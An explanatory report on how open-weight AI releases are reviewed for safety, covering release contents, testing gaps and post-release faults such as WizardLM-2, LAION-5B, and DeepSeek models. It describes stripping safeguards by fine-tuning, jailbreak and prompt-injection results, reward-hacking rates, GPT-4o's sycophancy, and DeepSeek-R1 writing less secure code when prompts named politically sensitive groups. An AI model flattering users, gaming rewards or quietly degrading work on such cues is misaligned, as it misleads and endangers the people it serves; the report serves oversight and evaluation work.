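# Reviewing safety-relevant changes before an open-weight AI model is published

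## What an open-weight release contains and why it cannot be recalled

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy that they can run on their own machines, study, alter and pass on. With a hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send their requests there. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published open-weight models, most of them through Hugging Face, an online platform that holds more than two million models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

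Developers often release new versions of open-weight models. A new version can differ from the last in its data, training, files or how people access it. Any such difference is a safety-relevant change if it could alter the model's capacity for harm, its safeguards or its values. To find these changes before publication, a reviewer needs to know what a release contains and which parts of the model's development leave evidence that others can check.

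### What the developer publishes

One example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025 together with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI describes its contents on the download page, *gpt-oss-120b*, and in a longer technical document, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Most of the download is the weights, which are 116.8 billion parameters in 60.8 GiB of files. It also includes a tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model processes and has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A chat template wraps every message in markers that identify its author. The markers matter because OpenAI trained the model to resolve conflicting instructions by rank, with the system message first, then the developer's, the user's, the model's own and finally the output of tools. A faulty template that put a user's words in the place of the system message would give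 them authority OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI also warns that the model does not work correctly without its own format.

A release also includes default settings. Users of gpt-oss choose between low, medium and high reasoning effort with a short phrase in the system message. OpenAI found that longer reasoning raised accuracy on most tasks, so a test at the low setting can understate the model's capability at the high setting.

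Many releases include quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory. OpenAI stored most of the gpt-oss weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets the larger model run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. It post-trained the models in this format and ran all its evaluations on it, so the results apply to the weights at the precision it published. There is no such assurance for other releases, because third parties often do the quantising. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. In the most recent year, three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads. Many users therefore run files that the original developer did not make and probably did not test.

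The last two items, the licence and the model card, are documents. The licence sets out what users may do with the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate usage policy. Licence terms may be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this. The model card describes how the developer made and tested the model and what its limits are. OpenAI used the term "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the model into their own systems and make their own decisions about safeguards.

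### What the developer usually keeps back

Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training code. A fully open model is published with its weights, training data and training code. Most releases don't meet the best-known definition of "open source", maintained by the Open Source Initiative, because they don't include detailed enough information about the training data. People still often use the term for all downloadable models.

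Longpre and colleagues measured the trend by labelling 2,875 heavily downloaded models by hand. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data the developer had disclosed and made available. By 2025 the share was about 39%. The figures weight each model by its downloads, so they reflect what people use rather than everything developers upload, and use is arguably more relevant to a reviewer.

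OpenAI describes the gpt-oss pretraining data in a few lines, as a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge and a cutoff of June 2024. OpenAI also says it filtered the data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Readers cannot check any of these claims against the data.

Developers report internal test results even less consistently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 for safeguards that matter particularly for open weights. Six reports mentioned safety-focused data selection, some in no more than three sentences. Only the gpt-oss documentation covered a tampering evaluation, which tests what a model can do after someone has modified its weights. Casper and colleagues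 caution that a developer may have done work its report does not mention. Outsiders cannot tell from the report whether it did.

### From raw data to download page

The making of a model runs through five steps, and a change at any of them can affect safety.

The developer first collects text, code and sometimes images, and filters out material that the model should not learn from. If a new version used a looser filter for texts on dangerous pathogens, nobody outside the company would see the change. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit even basic figures, such as how much data the filter removed. The developer may not notice at once either, since a filter's failure may only show at the end of a long training run.

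In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across this whole collection, which for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this step and is very hard to remove with later training. A change in the model's size is relevant to safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that removing a model's safeguards adds more dangerous capability the larger the model is. Anyone can see a change in size, because the files reveal the number of parameters. A new pretraining run at the same size is much harder to interpret, because the numbers in the files change but nobody can tell from them what the new data contained.

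Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some requests, reasons and uses tools. A point release, which is a new version built on the same base model, mainly changes this step. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adding one reward signal, or giving an existing one more weight, can shift the model's behaviour in ways that no single test covers. The published files contain the resulting model but no record of the reward signals, so outsiders can notice the shift only by testing for the behaviour that changed.

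Packaging is easier to follow from outside. The developer fixes the number format, writes the chat template and sets the defaults. The template is plain text, so anyone with both versions can compare them line by line. Outsiders can also see the number format in the files, but only the developer can say whether the safety tests ran before or after quantisation.

In the last step, the developer uploads the files to a platform, attaches a licence and decides whether users must first accept conditions or identify themselves (known as gating). Dropping the gating for a new version is a change in the mode of release that everyone can see. Outsiders see less of the earlier stages and least of the beginning, when the model acquires the knowledge that is hardest to remove later.

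### Why a mistake is harder to repair

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to post-training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

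The faulty version was in full service for only a few days. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a hosted model receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI credits its own monitoring, including user feedback, with discovering the problem, while Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluation.

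Casper and colleagues compare this episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. The comparison is about the remedies available to OpenAI and does not imply that the two models had equal faults. If a similar fault had been found in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and taken down the old files, but it could not have changed or removed the copies people had already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged when it published the model that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access once attackers have the weights. Taking files down makes a model less accessible, but existing copies remain and people can go on sharing them. Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected version helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

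The developer of an open-weight model also has no equivalent of the two days of monitoring that exposed the GPT-4o problem. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. Published weights run on private machines and send no data back to the developer. Even the number of users is hard to establish. Longpre and colleagues had to correct for automated software that repeatedly downloads old models without really using them, and they still call downloads a proxy for use.

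Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Hosted services surround the model with filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A developer can publish such filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. The model's training to refuse remains, but a modest amount of further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues report that even the most resistant methods withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial training when independent teams attacked them, and that people have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled. Hardware is not a great obstacle, since OpenAI advertises that users can fine-tune the smaller gpt-oss model on consumer equipment. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and that standard evaluations often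 fail to detect this.

Other developers also fine-tune a published model, quantise it or merge it with another, then upload the result under a new name. These descendants can inherit biases and vulnerabilities from the original. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications may then fail in the same way at the same time because they share a base model. If one skilled group strips the safeguards and re-uploads the model, less skilled users no longer need to remove them themselves. Researchers are developing tests that infer which model another descends from, but these cannot yet cover a platform of Hugging Face's size, and finding a flawed descendant does not correct it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

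Because an open-weight release cannot be recalled, each fault that gets through can do more harm than it would in a hosted model, though this doesn't make faults more likely. The harm also depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what available models and tools already make possible. If a weak model adds little risk, an irreversible mistake in it may do little harm. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one, which matters when new versions appear every few months.

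### What publication lets outsiders examine

The access that prevents recall also allows scrutiny that a hosted service rarely permits. Researchers with the weights can examine the model's internal computations, which is necessary for much interpretability research, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. They can test the model with modifications an attacker would use instead of guessing at these through an interface. They can also check a developer's claims without asking permission. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek-R1 as an example because it made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

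Downloaded weights also stay the same, which makes it easier to compare versions. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to ChatGPT in advance, and later admitted that its release notes gave too little information about what had changed. Ordinary ChatGPT users had no copy of the earlier model to test against the new one. Anyone who has kept two open-weight versions can put the same questions to both, as often as they like, and publish the differences.

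This scrutiny has limits. Without the training data and code, outsiders can observe a behaviour but often cannot establish where it came from, because they cannot repeat the training. Scrutiny also depends on people with the skill and time to do it. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and some impose terms that obstruct testing. The largest limit is timing. Unless the developer admits testers early, for instance through a staged release that widens access step by step, outside testing begins on the day the weights become public, so any problem it finds is already in circulation.

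## How release pace affects the scrutiny a model gets

Outside testers usually come in so late that the developer's own tests are the main chance to find a fault in time. A company that publishes new versions in quick succession has less time for those tests. Many open-weight models appear with little published safety testing. This is well documented, but there is much weaker evidence that fast releases are the cause.

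### How fast new models arrive

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. A family is a group of models that share a name and documentation, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. That is an average of one family every 13 days. The actual pace may be faster, since the review may not include every family. Özcan and colleagues had a similar impression in July 2025, when they wrote that more capable models seemed to appear every other week.

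A single developer releases models less often than the field as a whole. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and a major update, R1-0528, about four months later, on 28 May. In between, OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger closed models, and the update brought R1's performance close to theirs again. In October 2025, GLM-4.5 was the most downloaded of the models that the Chinese developer Z.AI had released that year. A year later, the company had reached GLM-5.3.

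Competition with closed models is one reason developers hurry to release open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a capability measure that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many test results. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, and in 2024 at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. For a developer four months behind its rivals, an extra month of testing is a considerable delay.

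### What a short cycle does to testing

A developer can release new versions often without shortening the safety tests. Suppose it finishes a version every eight weeks and a safety review takes four. If the training team starts on the next version while the reviewers test the current one, each version comes out four weeks later than it would without a review, but users still get a new one every eight weeks.

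Problems arise when a review takes longer than the interval between versions. If a review takes twelve weeks and a new version is ready every eight, the developer would finish the next version before learning what was wrong with the last one, and the new version could contain the same fault. Reviewers would also be working on two versions at once half of the time, which requires more staff and computing power. So the ratio of review time to release interval matters more than the interval alone.

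Repairs can take much longer than tests. A developer can correct a chat template in minutes, but Casper and colleagues point out that a failed filter on the pretraining data may mean retraining the model from scratch. A team that finds such a failure a week before a planned release has a strong incentive to publish anyway, or to cover the problem with additional post-training that users can later undo. A short release cycle could therefore do harm even if the developer ran every planned test.

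The same calculation applies to outside testers, but across all developers at once. The average number of reviews in progress equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. If a new family arrives every 13 days, an institute that reviews every one would have about two reviews under way at any time if each took four weeks, and about five if each took ten weeks. Both durations are illustrative assumptions. This would be a heavy load for one institute but possible for the field as a whole.

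Actual coverage seems thinner than that. One commenter in the online discussion *How far behind are open models* said that METR last evaluated a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2, in November 2025. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. A forum comment is weak evidence about METR's work, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* likewise reports that most public data on model safety come from the developers' own tests.

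### What developers report about their tests

Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and assess the 37 families against those numbered PE1 to PE4. Only one family fulfilled all four, and most (at least 19) fulfilled none.

Tse and colleagues describe one way to make testing proportionate to a model's capability. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive tests before release, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them should get standardised tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. On this view, light testing can be reasonable for a weak model, so a count of missing tests is hard to interpret without knowing how capable each model was.

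Another reason for caution about the RAND result is that Paskov and colleagues published their criteria on 4 May 2026, after all the models in the review had come out. The result shows how far common practice is from what these specialists recommend, not that developers broke a rule they had accepted or dropped tests they had intended to run.

Casper and colleagues looked at disclosure more directly. From the organisations that had released general-purpose models in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and chose each one's most downloaded model from that year. They also added six image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. For each model, they recorded how much the technical documentation said about five kinds of safeguard: nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. The table shows how many models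 had documentation that mentioned each safeguard at all.

| Safeguard | Ten text and multimodal families | Six image and video generators |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused data selection | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Means of tracing copies and descendants | 0 | 0 |

Of the 80 possible entries, 71 are therefore blank. The other nine vary a good deal in depth. IBM gave data selection its own section in the Granite-3.3 documentation, while Google and Alibaba wrote no more than three sentences about it for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Some entries describe later safety training instead of how pretraining data was filtered. But the table also understates what some companies did, because it leaves out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published for use alongside their main models.

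METR (2025) reviewed the methods of the one tampering evaluation, OpenAI's for gpt-oss, and recorded which of its own requests for clarification OpenAI had met. OpenAI had set out its assumptions about attackers and published several graphs for a version of the model trained not to refuse. It had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability, which its tests were meant to inform, so even in this best-documented case outsiders could not tell what result would have changed the decision.

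Stephen Casper co-authored both reviews, so they are not fully independent. They share the main conclusion that most developers of popular open-weight models have shown little evidence of testing suited to open weights.

### Whether speed is the cause

In Casper and colleagues' data, only gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open language model in about five years, had a tampering evaluation. This seems to support the idea that rapid releases leave less time for testing. But OpenAI also differs from most of the other developers in its budget, safety staff and existing procedures for closed models, so one case is not enough to tell whether the slow schedule explains the evaluation.

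Other entries are evidence against speed as the main cause. The documentation for two of the image and video generators, Stable Diffusion 1.x and Stable Video Diffusion, dates from 2021 and 2023, before the present rush of releases, and mentions none of the five safeguards. These generators are a different kind of product with different risks, so the comparison shows only that a developer can neglect safety without being under today's time pressure.

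Cost could also explain these gaps. Thorough tampering tests are expensive because an attacker can vary the training data, the learning rate, the number of steps and many other settings, and Casper and colleagues consider testing every combination computationally prohibitive. They also say that private companies have limited incentives to invest in robust safeguards for open models. But a single attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so cost explains incomplete testing better than it explains a complete lack of testing. It also doesn't explain why some of the world's richest companies reported so little.

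Weak norms better explain the gaps in scrutiny at Meta and Mistral. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta released what was then its most advanced open-weight series without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not require one to be published. Mistral, a French developer, had a framework for moderating user inputs but did no further testing of capabilities. Since nobody expected a particular set of tests, these developers faced few consequences for leaving them out.

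The law has added some pressure to evaluate models, but unevenly across jurisdictions. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover open and closed models, but according to Özcan and colleagues they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A developer in Hangzhou or California could therefore have skipped the tests that concern Paskov and colleagues without breaking any domestic rule.

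Some developers may also have decided that their models add too little risk to justify much testing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI test results that make this understandable. On a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed about as well. If two comparable models are already available to download, a third changes little. However, the best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which a developer would have missed if it compared its model only with other models.

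It has become harder to defend assuming, without testing, that a new model adds little risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The attacks worked on six Firefox releases and needed only one click from the victim. How much risk GLM-5.3 added depends on whether other available models could have done the same, which a developer can only find out by comparing them. An assumption of small added risk also does not explain well why DeepSeek-R1's report mentions none of the five safeguards, since the model was close to the frontier when it was released.

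Finally, Casper and colleagues caution that some of the missing tests may have been run but not published. A company might keep results private to protect trade secrets or to avoid giving attackers ideas, or because nobody asked for them.

Frequent releases probably worsen the effects of weak norms and high review costs. A company that releases six versions a year has to pay for six reviews, and if no rule or custom requires them, it is likely to put its schedule first. There is little published evidence for the stronger claim that releasing less often would be enough to make developers test properly.

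### What data would separate the explanations

Comparing releases by the same developer would be most useful, because its budget, safety culture and legal obligations change little from one version to the next, while the interval between versions can vary a lot. If a company consistently ran fewer tests on the versions it released soonest after their predecessors, and the changes in those versions were no smaller, speed would be a likely cause. The size of the changes matters because a minor update may both come sooner and need less testing.

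For such a comparison, developers would have to publish four dates for each version: when they froze the release candidate (the exact set of files proposed for publication), started the safety tests, finished them, and put the weights online. Readers cannot tell from release dates alone whether testers had two days or two months. If the tests regularly ended shortly before publication and the developer cut some of them for lack of time, that would be direct evidence that the release schedule limited testing. If a candidate sat unchanged for weeks while the company prepared its marketing, lack of time would be a weak explanation for skipped tests.

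Other comparisons would test the rival explanations. The period that Paskov and colleagues reviewed includes seven months before the European duties took effect and nine months after. A rise in testing among developers that sell in Europe, with no similar rise elsewhere, would suggest that legal duties matter. If developers limit testing mainly because they believe a release adds little risk, models near the frontier should receive much more testing than models far behind it. If cost limits testing, small developers should test less than large ones on the same schedule. Unpublished tests would come to light only if companies had to show their records confidentially to a regulator or auditor.

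It would also help to know whether rushed models turn out worse. iAfrica describes a tracker, launched by the AI safety startup Gray Swan, that covers 17 benchmarks and could supply independent results. In its first figures, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. But Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash had a 62.8% rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. The lowest rate, 0.8%, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose version number marks it as an update within a generation. Frequent updates are evidently compatible with good results on at least this test. A fairer test of the effect of speed would add each model's release interval to the data and compare open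 models only with other open models.

### The case against slowing down

Some critics of precaution believe delay is the greater danger. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. On this argument, a risk estimate consists of a probability, a severity and a degree of confidence in both, and many warnings about frontier models fall short on the third. Developers' safeguards are also only one line of defence, since banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers of synthetic DNA can control what they sell. Holding open models back has a definite disadvantage, because users who need the best systems must rent them from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt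 them.

Open models also help defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face investigated an attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the necessary reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a joint letter in July 2026 that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities. If an open model is released months late, defenders who rely on it have to use an older tool in the meantime.

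Short release cycles also bring repairs sooner. A developer that publishes every two months can correct a bias, a weak refusal or a bug in tool use within two months of hearing about it, while one that publishes yearly may leave its users with the fault for most of a year. This is a strong argument for short cycles when a fault harms users, because those who want the correction can install it. The argument is weak for capabilities that let users harm others, since people who want such a capability can keep the old weights.

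Demanding confident evidence creates a similar problem, since a government cannot withdraw open weights if later evidence shows that the model is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because capabilities are advancing quickly and people may recognise a dangerous threshold only after a model has crossed it. The disagreement is largely about whether it is worse to hold back a useful model needlessly for a while or to release a harmful one permanently.

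If every open-weight developer added two weeks of testing and nothing else changed, their average lag behind closed models would grow from four months to about four and a half. Adding three months would nearly double the lag. AI Frontiers' commentary objects mainly to the longer sort of delay, a standing gap between open and closed models. It accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document the decision to publish. Z.AI did something similar on a smaller scale when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until its safety evaluations were complete.

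Releasing models on a predictable schedule may improve scrutiny more than releasing them slowly. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* criticizes American open releases as one-off events that nobody can plan around. It proposes that American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each only after it passes an independent risk evaluation, in exchange for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. The institute mainly wants to win users from Chinese developers, but testers would also benefit because they could reserve staff and computing time before the release candidate was ready.

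## Problems that were found only after the weights were public

Faults found after publication are better documented than the effect of release schedules on testing, and a reviewer can ask which test would have found each one earlier. This section starts with two cases from 2022 to 2024, followed by cases involving DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI models released since January 2025.

### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. The largest was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model that Mistral had released the week before. The WizardLM team announced that this model outperformed all other open models in the team's own tests on highly complex tasks and came close to a version of GPT-4 in human ratings.

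A few hours later Microsoft deleted the models from GitHub and Hugging Face. The team had skipped toxicity testing, a required step that measures how often a model produces insults, threats, sexual content and similar material. In an apology reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process well.

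Microsoft deleted the models too late to keep them private. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to the same two platforms. The hosting company OctoAI also kept offering the largest model to customers, labeled "experimental".

OctoAI then asked Vijil, a company that tests AI agents, to run the kind of toxicity test that the WizardLM team had missed. On 9,900 prompts, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where a higher score means less toxicity. Its base model scored 89.46, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an earlier Mistral assistant, scored 92.93. These totals do not match the category results that OctoAI published with them. Weighting each category by its number of prompts gives 98.9 for WizardLM-2, 90.4 for the base model and 98.6 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. On either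 calculation, WizardLM-2 was less toxic than its base model, although it failed two of 50 adversarial prompts and the other models failed none. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result, but the figures do not suggest that Microsoft had released an unusually toxic model.

The failure was therefore procedural. An upload script that stays locked until every required test has a recorded result would have stopped the release, even if nobody remembered which tests were required. The team may have been rushing, since it published within about a week of the base model's release, but by its own account the problem was that it released models too rarely to know the procedure.

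### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

LAION, a nonprofit that provides datasets for machine learning, published LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original websites. IEEE Spectrum reports that many of the most popular downloadable image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, were trained on this data.

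In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION's dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. It had found more than 3,200 suspected images, according to Fortune (2023), of which at least 1,008 were confirmed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023). LAION says it developed filters for illegal content and applied them before releasing its datasets.

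The Stanford researchers relied mainly on hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from an image. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compare it with nonprofits' databases of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to look at the material. They reported the matches to the American clearing house for such cases, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Hash matching can identify only images that someone has already reported, so the researchers also searched for images similar to known ones and used automatic classifiers, according to their study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

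By then the dataset had been public for more than a year. LAION took it offline shortly before the Stanford report came out, but this did not affect existing copies. David Thiel, the report's lead author, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. In August 2024, eight months after the report, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version prepared with the Stanford group and two child protection organisations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION had removed thousands of links.

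Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing such models where feasible. Runway, a partner of Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 of the model from Hugging Face only around the time the cleaned dataset appeared, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). In November 2024, a case study by the child safety group Thorn for the Partnership on AI still called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk. In the sample of AI-generated abuse images that Thorn examined, 82.8% looked photorealistic, up from 66% in its earlier analysis.

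Hash matching before training would have caught the known images. LAION could have done it while compiling the links, and each developer could have done it after downloading the pictures. This would have kept the victims' images from being reused, but it might not have changed the model much, because the suspected images made up less than one in a million of the dataset's entries. Child protection researchers had long thought that image generators produce abuse imagery by combining what they learn from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Thorn cites this mixture as a further reason for the model's high risk. To prevent the capability, a developer would also have had to avoid putting both kinds of material in the same training set.

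### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Before the end of the month, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested it with 50 common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them, whereas other leading models showed at least partial resistance. The test was small, but if its prompts were typical of common jailbreaks, R1 would be unlikely to block more than about 6% of such prompts. DeepSeek could have run a test of this size in an afternoon.

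In November 2025, ten months after R1's release, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes a test with 50 programming tasks, such as connecting to a database or encrypting data. The system message told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these phrases was relevant to the task. With 121 versions of the message and five attempts at each task, every model in the study received 30,250 prompts.

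A second language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 of the same answers, and the second model was 91% accurate at recognising vulnerable code. R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without a sensitive phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the rise of 8.2 percentage points is 43% of the original rate. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

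The Tibet figure is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Each version of the message produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 versions to compare, the largest difference is probably partly due to chance, and CrowdStrike does not describe a correction for this. Chance is a less likely explanation for several related topics having the same effect. Mistakes by the automatic judge are also an unlikely explanation, because mistakes that affect all prompts equally tend to hide differences between them.

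R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often planned the task in detail in its visible reasoning, then gave a brief refusal as its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals must come from the weights. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers inherited much the same biases, often in a stronger form.

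Nobody has established the cause. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to bad behaviour in other areas. The explanation is plausible but untested. Only DeepSeek could test it, by giving the same tasks to versions of the model saved before and after any political training.

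DeepSeek had released several newer models by the time of CrowdStrike's report, but anyone who kept R1 or its smaller relative kept the behaviour too. An ordinary coding benchmark would not have revealed it, because its prompts do not mention Tibet. Testing pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant phrase does reveal it. A reviewer cannot try every phrase, but if a developer has trained a model to treat certain topics differently, those are the obvious ones to try.

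### DeepSeek-V3.1

DeepSeek published V3.1 in August 2025. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) described the model as optimised for Chinese chips. DeepSeek claimed that the model's reasoning mode matched R1-0528's answers and was faster. It also supplied sample prompts for coding and search agents, as Willison noted, so it evidently expected people to let the model act on files and websites.

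DeepSeek-V3.1 sometimes mixed Chinese into English text and inserted stray characters. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained that the Chinese character 极 often appeared in file paths while the model was editing a project. This would be a small nuisance in a chat, but an agent with a wrong path can fail to find a file or write to the wrong place. The fault mainly made the model less reliable, though it could become a safety problem when an agent works without supervision.

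Users noticed the fault, and DeepSeek thanked them for their feedback when it released a corrected version, V3.1-Terminus, on 22 September, about a month after the original. The correction may not have been complete. DeepSeek (2025) promised "no more random chars" in its English notice, but TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1 Terminus model with improved stability* (2025), which draws on the Chinese announcement, mentions only a reduction in rare character errors.

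DeepSeek switched its own app and online service to the new version, Terminus, at once. The corrected weights were a separate download, so other companies had to replace the model themselves. The Cursor user already knew that Terminus fixed the problem and was waiting for Cursor to adopt it.

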